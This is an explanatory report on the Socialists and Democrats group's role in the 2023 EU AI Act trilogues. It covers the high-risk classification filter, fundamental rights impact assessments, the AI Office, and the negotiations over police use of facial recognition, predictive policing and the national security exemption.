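# The S&amp;D Group in the 2023 EU AI Act trilogues under the Spanish presidency

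## What were the AI Act trilogues, and what did the S&D Group want from them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on a single text. They did so in five rounds of closed talks, called trilogues, between June and December 2023, with the Commission also taking part. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in Parliament, were well placed to influence the talks because Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the group, was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators.

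The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* describes four levels: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. The Act bans unacceptable uses. Companies may sell high-risk systems, for instance software that screens job applicants, only if they meet strict requirements. Limited risk mostly brings a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and minimal risk brings no new duties. Most of the dispute in 2023 was about which uses to ban, which to class as high-risk, and what to do with models like the one behind ChatGPT, which have no single use and so are hard to assign to a level.

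### How a trilogue works

The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, traces them to an informal practice of the early 1990s. They are now the normal way to pass EU law, and 973 were held in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Parliament and the Council each adopt a position beforehand. The negotiators then work through a table with four columns, one each for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, and one for the compromise. Staff settle the easier rows in technical meetings, and the politicians negotiate the rest.

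The Commission is supposed to help Parliament and the Council reach agreement. Its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, promised in June 2023 that it would be "an honest broker". Del Monte cites an expert who thinks that in practice the Commission often defends its own draft instead.

The country holding the rotating presidency negotiates for the Council, but it needs the consent of Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, to go beyond the Council's agreed position. The member states had unanimously adopted that position, called the general approach, on 6 December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the presidency to Coreper dated 24 November, records that the presidency had already obtained a revised mandate on 14 July, 19 September and 20 October, and was seeking a further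 revision.

Parliament constrained its negotiators differently. Under the rules of procedure in force at the time (European Parliament, 2023), the rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, led the negotiating team, and every political group could send a shadow rapporteur. The team reported to the committee after each trilogue. Any provisional deal then had to win a majority in committee, in a single vote on the whole package, and another in plenary.

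Benifei had to negotiate for the whole Parliament, not just his own group. Shadow rapporteurs from rival groups could watch him do it, and he needed far more votes than the S&D had to pass the final deal. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) gives an idea of how much he depended on other groups. When two committees jointly adopted the draft mandate on 11 May, the 83 members who voted in favour included 23 from the S&D, 26 from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), 14 from the liberal Renew group and 11 from the Greens. All 23 S&D members who voted backed the text, but they made up little more than a quarter of the majority. The rules allow a rapporteur to give ground on the mandate, and no trilogue could succeed otherwise, but a rapporteur who gives away too much has to explain it to colleagues who can vote the deal down.

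### The negotiators

Benifei headed the Italian Democratic Party's delegation in Parliament. His co-rapporteur was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew. From July, they negotiated with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence. Commissioner Thierry Breton represented the Commission. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, records that these four gave the joint press conference after the final round.

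Other important S&D members included Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the group who was responsible for its digital policy. Petar Vitanov of Bulgaria spoke for the group in the June plenary debate, and Juan Fernando López Aguilar of Spain chaired the civil liberties committee, one of the two committees responsible for the Act.

The group's president, Iratxe García Pérez, was also Spanish. Her party, the Spanish Socialists, led both the S&D Group in Parliament and the Spanish government, which represented the Council in the trilogues from 1 July.

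The party tie between the Spanish presidency and the S&D may have made it easier for them to talk, but it did not give them a common position. A presidency bargains on instructions from 27 governments, many of which had no Socialists in them. Speaking in Parliament in June, Benifei singled out the "worrying words" of Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, on facial recognition. In the November note from the Council of the European Union, the Spanish presidency advised the ambassadors to keep almost all of the Council's exemptions for police, which was not what the S&D had asked for.

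### The calendar

The same note sets out the first four rounds and schedules the fifth:

- 14 June: the institutions outlined their priorities and gave their staff a broad mandate to work on the entire text.
- 18 July: they agreed some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation.
- 2–3 October, Strasbourg: they closed more of the easy parts but failed to settle high-risk classification, the list of high-risk uses or the law's scope.
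- 24 October, Brussels: they returned to high-risk classification and explored foundation models (the 2023 term for large models usable for many tasks), governance and policing.
- 6–8 December, Brussels: the last round, which ended in a political agreement.

Press reports count the trilogues differently. The Council counts the June meeting as the first, held in the evening after Parliament's vote, when Sweden still had the presidency. A week later, Mangin's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue* reported Benifei as confirming that "the first political negotiations" would be on 18 July. The July round was the first under Spain and the first with much bargaining.

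### What the group asked for

On 14 June, the day Parliament adopted its mandate, the group published a list of what it had got into the text, in the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. As a record of its aims for the trilogues, the list is the best there is:

- a ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces;
- a ban on predictive policing, meaning AI that forecasts who will offend or where;
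- a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as border management, law enforcement and education;
- a duty on companies and authorities that deploy an AI system to assess its impact on fundamental rights;
- a duty on employers to bring in the trade unions and seek an agreement with them before they introduce AI at work;
- coverage of systems like ChatGPT.

The title credits S&D leadership with all this, as is usual in press releases, but the group's own contribution varied considerably from item to item.

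Of the S&D Group's demands, the trade union clause has the best claim to being the group's own. Benifei raised it in the plenary debate of 13 June, and the members who spoke for Renew, the Greens and the Left did not, according to the transcript in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). The Left's speaker, Kateřina Konečná, instead wanted a ban on using AI to monitor employees without their consent. It was never quite clear how much the union clause was meant to require of employers. In the debate, Benifei described a duty to discuss the system with unions. The group's statement referred to reaching an agreement, but a few paragraphs later Benifei called the requirement "mandatory consultation".

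The impact assessment was a priority for both the S&D and the Greens. In *Tightening the guardrails for AI*, an article he wrote after the vote, Benifei called it very important for his group because only the organisation using a system knows the context and the people it will apply the system to. A developer who sells hiring software cannot know who will apply for a job at a particular warehouse. Kim van Sparrentak, speaking for the Greens, listed the assessment among the things she was proud of. The Council's general approach did not require one.

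The S&D, Renew, the Greens and the Left all supported the three bans, though not in identical form. Tudorache told the plenary, without qualification, that "we don't want predictive policing", and Svenja Hahn, for Renew, said that biometric surveillance of public space had no place in the EU. Van Sparrentak wanted emotion recognition banned too. Cornelia Ernst of the Left wanted a ban on all facial recognition, including searches of recorded footage, which was more than the S&D had settled for.

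Almost no one appears to have opposed covering ChatGPT. Tudorache spoke of "overwhelming consensus among all political groups". The groups differed over how strict the rules should be, and Hahn stressed that Renew had preferred quality standards to a high-risk label.

Parliament's mandate also covered much more than the S&D list. Benifei's article describes a European AI Office with its own legal personality, independent of the Commission, and a new condition that a system must pose a "significant risk" of harm before the law treats it as high-risk. The group left both out of its statement. The risk condition narrowed the Commission's proposal, so it was not an obvious point for a centre-left group to promote. Konečná attacked it from the left, arguing that AI which decides who gets a job or a university place is always high-risk and that the text no longer automatically treated it that way.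 Four of the six Left members who took part in the May committee vote opposed the text and the other two abstained.

### Benifei's own lines

Some of Benifei's statements in these weeks were separate from both the group's list and Parliament's mandate. The trade publication Global Data Review reported on 1 June, in *AI Act rapporteur lays out red lines ahead of negotiations* (2023), that he had identified the main areas of contention for the coming talks. He was more specific in his speech of 13 June, when he promised to fight the Council over biometric surveillance in public spaces, which he said had no proven security benefit and proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error. He also warned that voluntary schemes for companies, such as the Commission's AI Pact, must not replace binding rules.

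Breton had told Parliament that the Act would not take effect until 2026, well after the 2024 European elections. Benifei also wanted the rules on foundation models and generative AI to apply sooner. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* quotes him calling this "a personal opinion". The S&D's statement attributes a similar remark to him, in which he asked only that the negotiators examine whether this was technically and legally feasible. He was still pressing the idea a week later.

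### The vote of 14 June

Parliament adopted the mandate as a whole by a landslide, with 499 votes to 28 and 93 abstentions. The ban on live facial recognition, the part the S&D listed first, did not have such broad support.

The committee text banned live identification in public without exceptions, but let police search recorded footage to investigate serious crimes if a judge authorised it. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* describes the permission to search recorded footage as something the EPP had obtained after losing a committee vote on live use. Benifei reasonably presented the arrangement as a good compromise that the S&D had secured, but the group's position going into the trilogues therefore already included a concession to the centre-right.

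A week before the plenary, the EPP proposed amendments to allow live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or find suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. Speaking for the group, Jeroen Lenaers argued that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. Vitanov responded by citing a Pentagon test in which soldiers had fooled an AI detector, one of them disguised as a tree. He concluded that people who want to hide will manage to do so, while innocent people suffer.

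Both arguments are weaker than they sound. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but not whether cameras would make a search faster. The soldiers in Vitanov's example were evading software that detects human figures, not software that matches a missing child's face. His better point was the evidence of racial bias, which he said would exist whichever government used the system.

The amendments failed. Members also argued over whether the EPP had broken its word. Benifei thought it had: "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face." Andreas Schwab of the EPP replied in the debate that his group had asked for separate votes on these exceptions since the committee stage, so nobody should have been surprised.

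The digital rights network EDRi, which had campaigned for the ban, called the result "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide", which seems right. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report that the ban survived by 335 votes to 235, a margin of 100, and that an EPP recital praising the benefits of live identification lost by 327 to 233, a margin of 94. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) puts the margins on the separate biometric votes at between 38 and 94. The margin of 100 falls outside that range, so one of the two accounts must be slightly off, but this makes little difference to the overall picture. In a Parliament of 705 members, twenty changing sides would have reversed the closest of these votes.

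Benifei had a clear mandate to ban live facial recognition without exceptions, but several governments had already said they would not accept such a ban. Parliament would vote on the final deal as a package, and the EPP was very unlikely to reject that package over exceptions it had asked for. If Benifei gave way, he had to worry about losing votes from the Greens, the Left, some of the liberals and his own group.

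## How did the negotiators settle which AI systems are high-risk and who enforces the law?

The negotiators began with the high-risk category, which affects far more companies than facial recognition, the issue they left until last. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, any AI system meant for a use listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring or policing, automatically counted as high-risk.

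### The filter

An automatic rule covers a lot of trivial software. For example, a program that finds duplicate job applications is part of hiring but is unlikely to harm anyone. By the time the trilogues started, Parliament and the Council both wanted to exempt such systems from the strict requirements. The conditions for exemption became known as the filter.

Under the Council's version, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Parliament's June mandate made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". Parliament's test was vaguer, but it required a provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) to notify a national authority if it thought its system was exempt. The authority then had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system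 and started selling it before the three months were up risked a fine.

The Spanish presidency tried to merge the two versions in a note to the ambassadors dated 25 September, which the Council of the European Union has since published. Systems on the list would be high-risk by default. A provider could decide that its own system was an exception if the system met one of three conditions:

- it performed a narrow procedural task "of low complexity";
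- it only confirmed or improved an accessory factor in a human assessment;
- it did preparatory work for such an assessment.

Systems that profiled people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, could not qualify for an exception. A provider claiming an exception had to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, could carry out spot checks and fine companies that had misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

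The September text dropped Parliament's three-month review, under which officials would have received every claim of exemption. Authorities would now see a claim only if they sought it out, which was a substantial loss for anyone worried about abuse of the filter.

Yet according to the presidency, the two sides were still divided because Parliament wanted looser conditions, to give providers "more flexibility" in classifying their systems. That is surprising, given that Parliament's team had a centre-left co-leader. But the presidency was describing the position of Parliament as a whole, in one sentence addressed to its own side, which doesn't show that the S&D wanted this. In its public statements from the summer, the S&D gave no sign of wanting more leeway for companies. The pressure more likely came from the EPP and parts of Renew. Still, the mandate Benifei was defending contained a filter,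 and he did not try to remove it.

On 7 September, 118 organisations called the filter a "dangerous loophole", blamed lobbying by large technology companies, and asked for the Commission's automatic rule back. AlgorithmWatch published their statement as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Aszódi, 2023). Their worry was reasonable, since a company deciding whether the high-risk rules apply to it has a financial interest in concluding that they don't. But the automatic rule would have had drawbacks too, and by September neither Parliament nor the Council was defending it.

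Agence Europe's *AI Act’—negotiators from EU Council and European Parliament agree on requirements* reports that the negotiators approved the requirements for high-risk systems at the 2–3 October round. They did not approve the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

On 13 October, before the next round, Parliament's Legal Service circulated a text criticising the filter. The consultancy Publyon writes that the lawyers challenged the legality of the whole approach and that policymakers seem to have largely ignored them. The press called the document a legal opinion, but when Alexander Schmalenberger asked for a copy, Parliament replied that the Legal Service had adopted no formal opinion and had only written an informal "non-paper" (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*). A non-paper is not binding, so Benifei and Tudorache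 were free to disregard it, though it is a little uncomfortable to go against the advice of the lawyers who defend Parliament's laws in court.

The co-rapporteurs went ahead with a revised text that kept the filter and now had four conditions, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. It also kept the rule on profiling and the fines for misclassification, and gave the Commission power to adjust the conditions later. On 24 October the negotiators agreed on the mechanism. Benifei then briefed Parliament's two lead committees. According to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023), he told them that the filter would exempt narrow procedural tools and tools that improve the quality of human work, but never systems that profile people.

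### What Article 6(3) says

In the adopted Act, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. This applies where the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of something a human has already completed;
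- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- (d) prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

Providers got some of the extra leeway that the presidency said Parliament was asking for. The negotiators removed the words "of low complexity" from the first condition and added the condition on decision patterns. The Commission can amend the conditions later, but not in a way that lowers the overall level of protection.

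Software that converts CVs into a standard layout starts out on the high-risk list if it is meant for recruitment. But reformatting is a narrow procedural task, and the Act's recitals give a very similar example, software that turns unstructured data into structured data. The provider can therefore write down its reasoning, register the product and sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

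The other product reads the same CVs and ranks the candidates. Ranking people on the basis of their personal data is profiling, so the product is high-risk even if the recruiter often ignores the ranking. Its provider might argue that the ranking is only preparatory because a recruiter makes the decision, but that would not change the classification.

In hiring, the profiling rule settles most cases, because almost any tool that judges individual applicants will profile them. Products that only partly judge applicants are harder to classify. For example, a converter that also highlights "relevant experience" has started to evaluate people, and its provider is the first to decide whether that makes it high-risk.

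The negotiators had less trouble with the list of high-risk systems, apart from the police and migration entries, which they put off. The Council had wanted to exempt small companies that use their own AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The presidency proposed dropping this exemption, arguing that the harm to a customer does not depend on the company's size.

### Deployers, impact assessments and trade unions

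The filter determines what a system's developer has to do. Two of the S&D's June demands, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the clause on trade unions, instead concerned the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Parliament's mandate required deployers of high-risk systems in general to carry out the assessment before first use. It had to cover the foreseeable impact on fundamental rights, specific risks to marginalised people, and harm to the environment, and include a detailed plan for mitigating the harms. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (2023) reproduces some of the required contents. A deployer that could not produce a mitigation plan was not supposed to use the system. Larger deployers also had to give affected groups and other outsiders six weeks to respond.

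The Council had not asked for an assessment, but in its note of 24 November the presidency told the ambassadors that including some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal and closely linked to the dispute over bans and police exceptions. The presidency wanted to offer a "light version" that only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest would have to carry out. They could skip anything their data protection assessment already covered, and a simple notification to the authority could replace the six-week consultation.

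Article 27 of the adopted Act is close to that offer. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The negotiators added deployers, such as banks and insurers, that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These organisations must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the AI Office. The negotiators dropped the environmental element and the duty not to use a system without a mitigation plan.

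In a Council note of January 2024, the presidency, by then Belgian, told ambassadors that the final rules on fundamental rights impact assessments were "relatively easy to comply with". For the S&D, that was the problem, because Benifei's June argument for the assessment applies as much to a private warehouse choosing between job applicants as to a town hall, yet Article 27 does not require the warehouse to do one. The group can fairly say that the assessment exists only because Parliament insisted on it, but most private employers are exempt.

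The trade union clause shrank further. Parliament's mandate would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system at work, and to inform the employees affected. Employers would have had to seek an agreement but not obtain one, which is why the S&D described the clause in two ways in June.

Article 26(7) of the Act keeps only the duty to inform. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace. An employer that has told them that software will rank staff for promotion has met this duty, even if the union objects. Existing EU and national rules on consultation still apply, and Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers. Works councils in countries with strong consultation rights therefore lose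 nothing, but workers in countries with weak ones got much less than the S&D had asked for.

### Who enforces the law

Parliament and the Council also began with different positions on enforcement. The Council wanted national authorities to supervise AI systems and an AI Board of member state representatives to coordinate them. Parliament wanted the independent AI Office proposed in its mandate. The Council's approach was reasonable for ordinary AI systems, because member states already had authorities that check products. It was much harder to justify for foundation models, because a few companies make the most capable ones and sell them everywhere, so 27 national authorities would each have needed experts to examine the same models.

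The presidency accepted this reasoning in a note of 17 October from the Council of the European Union. The note described an AI Office that would enforce the rules on foundation models across the EU. The office could demand documents, organise audits, investigate alerts and, as a last resort, suspend a model. It would sit inside the Commission to save the cost of setting up a new body, but would present itself to the public as "a self-standing organisation". Levies on the most capable models and the most widely used systems could pay for its extra staff. Parliament objected to the levies, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), and the adopted Act does not include them.

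Benifei wanted to leave some of the details to this office instead of fixing them all in the law. That makes sense for a technology that changes faster than legislation can. It also makes the office's independence more important, since whoever controls the office would be filling in parts of the law.

The talks stalled on 10 November, when a technical meeting broke down because France and Germany, supported by Italy, would not accept binding rules for foundation models. They preferred codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with the American ones. Parliament's representatives walked out to show that they would not accept a law without rules for foundation models.

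The dispute also threatened the AI Office. In a Council of the European Union note of 28 November, the presidency made the new governance structure "subject to the acceptance" of rules for general-purpose models, as foundation models were now called. A central enforcer would have little to do if the ambassadors rejected those rules.

The objection led the presidency to propose lighter obligations. In October it had envisaged that outside experts, vetted by the AI Office, would regularly attack the most capable models to find their weaknesses, and that independent auditors would check compliance. By late November it was promising the ambassadors "only very limited obligations", which companies could meet by following codes of practice. It now proposed presuming that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic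 steps).

The December deal moved partway back towards Parliament's position. It lowered the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Council's figure but still higher than Parliament had first wanted. Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. Providers can still comply by following codes of practice, but if the AI Office judges a code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules.

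The negotiators split enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, including the hiring tools in the example above. The AI Board kept the composition the Council wanted and gained more tasks. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office formal alerts about dangerous models, and an advisory forum lets companies, academics and civil society give their views. The S&D could welcome EU-level enforcement for the models that mattered most, but Parliament's mandate had called for an independent agency, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.

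### The 2026 amendment

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to postpone them because technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready in time (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the amendment, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 16 June, and the Council formally adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The rules for systems on the Annex III list will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

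More than three years after the deal of 24 October 2023, no provider has yet had to use the filter. The impact assessment and the duty to inform workers, which are in the same chapter of the Act, do not apply yet either.

The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration of filtered-out systems, which would have left providers with only an internal document that authorities could see on request. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), the final amendment changes the registration requirement but does not remove it. Registration matters because, once Parliament had given up its three-month review, the database was the main way for an authority or a journalist to learn that a company had exempted itself.

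The AI Office's powers have tended to grow. The original Act let it supervise an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. The Commission proposed making the office solely responsible for such systems and adding AI built into very large online platforms and search engines to its remit. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), the adopted text clarifies the division of roles between the office and national authorities. The office's work on models has also moved faster than the high-risk rules. Obligations for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the one-year grace period on fines ended in August 2026.

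The S&D very probably voted for the amendment. Parliament's two lead committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The group holds just under a fifth of Parliament's seats, so it would have had about 21 of those 112 votes. Only 19 members opposed the amendment or abstained, and some of them surely came from other groups. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that in the plenary debate the conservative ECR announced it would abstain because the changes did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

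## What happened to the S&D Group's demands on police use of AI?

The S&D wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public. The adopted Act bans only police use, with three exceptions. Most of the group's other proposed bans on police AI also ended up narrower, although in several places the final text is stricter than what governments were still demanding in the last days of the talks.

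The table shows how six uses of AI were treated in Parliament's mandate, the presidency's package of 17 October, the text the Council tabled in the December round, and the adopted law. Henning published the December text in *The Member States' Wish List*. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces, either live ("real-time") or in recordings ("post"). Biometric categorisation means sorting people by traits such as race or religion, based on their faces or bodies.

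| Use | Parliament, June | Presidency, October | Council, December | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification | Full ban | Ban for police, with three exceptions; 16 crimes | Three exceptions; 19 crimes | Three exceptions; 16 crimes |
| Post identification | Ban, unless a judge authorises a targeted search over a serious crime | High-risk; authorisation to search for a known individual, or only notification | High-risk; notification only | High-risk; authorisation for targeted searches, but not to identify a suspect for the first time |
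| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Limited ban in all four areas, or only in work and education | Ban in work and education | Ban in work and education |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban for sensitive traits | Ban for politics, religion and sexual orientation; police exception | Ban for more traits, including race; police exception | Ban on inferring the December traits; exception for labelling and filtering data, including in policing |
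| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences by individuals or groups | Ban on restricting someone's rights solely because of an AI prediction | Ban on investigating someone solely because of an AI prediction | Ban on predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | Ban | Governments open to a ban | Ban | Ban |

The ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping photos in bulk from the internet or CCTV was the easiest to agree. On emotion recognition, the presidency was still considering a limited ban for police and border guards in October, but by 24 November it was offering a ban only in workplaces and schools. The adopted ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Police can therefore use software that supposedly detects lies, although an employer cannot use AI to monitor whether staff are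 happy. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) calls it illogical to leave out policing and migration. The criticism is fair, because a suspect or an asylum seeker has more to lose from a wrong reading than most employees do.

Parliament did better on predictive policing. In October, the Spanish ambassador had told colleagues that it was an important tool for police, according to minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). The Council's December text would have banned police from investigating someone solely because of an AI prediction, and only where they had neither reasonable suspicion nor a meaningful human assessment. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, quoted in European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, complained that a leaked version was so vague "it wouldn't ban any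 existing system".

The adopted ban covers the prediction itself, not just what police do with it, but still only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or assessing personality traits. Police can use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on facts linking a person to a crime.

### Live facial recognition

Parliament's full ban would have covered shops and football clubs as well as police. The adopted ban leaves those to data protection law. Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary to:

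- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

These resemble the exceptions that the EPP proposed unsuccessfully in June. Neither the October package nor the Council's December text included the search for missing people in general, so on this point the adopted law allows police more than the governments' own draft did.

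The Commission's draft allowed live searches for suspects of any of the 32 crimes covered by the European Arrest Warrant. In October, the presidency proposed cutting the list to 16. France, Italy and five other countries pushed for a longer list in late November, as Maggiore and colleagues report, and the December text had 19. The final annex also has 16 crimes, but the negotiators changed the October list by adding environmental crime and the hijacking of aircraft and ships, and dropping arson and "racism and xenophobia". Computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods, which the Council had added in December, were also removed.

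Suppose police want to use the cameras in a railway station to find a murder suspect. Their country must first have passed a law allowing this. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must then authorise the search and limit it to the time, area and people necessary. The police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. A match alone can never justify a decision that has adverse legal effects on the person.

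The Council's December text allowed 48 hours and let police postpone the impact assessment in an emergency. The final talks tightened both rules but loosened the requirement for a judge, to which the December text had allowed no administrative alternative.

Police cannot use live identification to find a suspected pickpocket. But they can run the recorded footage through facial recognition the next day, and they do not need authorisation if they are identifying the suspect for the first time.

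### The less visible exceptions

Before the trilogues, the Council wanted to exempt police and border authorities completely from registering high-risk systems in the EU database. The adopted Act requires them to register these systems, but with less information and in a non-public section that supervisors can consult but journalists and the people affected cannot. EDRi considered the police exemptions a major loss for public oversight.

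The EU's large migration and police databases, such as the Schengen Information System and Eurodac, hold data on millions of migrants and got a long grace period. The Commission had wanted to exempt AI components already in use unless a later law significantly changed them. Parliament wanted all of them to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force, or by August 2028. The adopted deadline is the end of 2030. Parliament obtained an end date, but the databases have longer to comply than small companies that sell hiring software.

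Police can also begin using a high-risk system in an emergency before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Parliament insisted that a judge approve any decision to skip the check. The presidency told the ambassadors in its November note, published by the Council of the European Union, that this was unacceptable, and offered instead to restore the Commission's power to review such decisions. Under the adopted Act, police can request approval from the market surveillance authority while using the system or afterwards. The Act also requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

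The national security exemption is the broadest. France told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs", and eight countries later supported it. The Council's December text excluded AI used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and separately protected the member states' powers over national security. The adopted Article 2(3) widened that exemption by adding "national security" to the exclusively military and defence purposes. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

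The Act's national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so cameras that also serve ordinary policing remain subject to the Act. Maggiore and colleagues therefore probably go too far in concluding that police could now freely monitor climate protests by citing national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher they interviewed, points out that the EU's top court has interpreted national security exceptions very restrictively. Still, a government makes the first judgement about its own security needs, and people rarely go to court over surveillance they don't know about.

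### From the pledge to the November offer

At a meeting with 20 NGOs, co-hosted by Benifei, members from the S&D, Renew, the Greens and the Left made several commitments not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Campaigners could hold Parliament's negotiators to these commitments. Breyer's press release is undated, but Benifei and Hahn both spoke of Parliament's position as unfinished, so the meeting took place before June 2023 and was not a tactic in the autumn talks.

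Benifei promised to do his best to have "a complete ban in the Parliament", and he kept that promise. The commitment about the final deal was vaguer, since a ban with exceptions is arguably still a ban. Birgit Sippel, the S&D's coordinator on the civil liberties committee, left less room for compromise, saying that even error-free systems would be unacceptable.

By November, Parliament was seriously considering a trade with the governments. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that Parliament would allow live identification only for suspects of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. In return, the governments would accept bans on face scraping, on categorising people by sensitive traits, and on emotion recognition at work and in education. Predictive policing was still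 unresolved.

A full ban on live use was never really available to Parliament. There would be no law without the governments, and the presidency was warning the ambassadors about the governments' "very limited flexibilities". Parliament was giving up its best-known demand partly for things it was likely to get anyway. The governments were already open to the scraping ban in October, and the presidency had suggested banning emotion recognition at work and in education. But the conditions for live use were worth bargaining over, and Parliament made most of its gains there.

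### 6–8 December

The last trilogue began at about 3:30 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators spent the night on other matters, mainly foundation models, and reached the bans only at 6 a.m. "We were exhausted," the official said. The Council's draft on police use was titled "Prohibitions – final deal", though Parliament had not yet agreed to it. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full. After 22 hours, Breton announced a break until 9 a.m. on Friday.

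The Council's demands reportedly split the S&D. Citing Euractiv, Henning writes that García Pérez, the group's president, supported them, as did Tudorache at least for a time, while Benifei opposed them. Parliament's team then agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans. Henning suggests that García Pérez wanted a success for her party, which governed Spain. This is plausible but second-hand, and Henning quotes no response from any of the three.

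Estrella Dura, a Spanish Socialist website, gives a more flattering account, calling the presidency's role instrumental. It counts the Spanish Socialist delegation's contribution, through Ibán García del Blanco, as part of that role. He negotiated for Parliament's legal affairs committee, which had exclusive competence for human oversight and several transparency rules. The account shows that the Spanish Socialists wanted credit for the deal, but not that García Pérez pressed Benifei to accept the Council's text.

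On Friday, the two sides went through proposals in separate rooms, with technical meetings in between. When Agence Europe published *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, negotiators had made progress on the bans but were still arguing over the safeguards for police. They agreed shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks.

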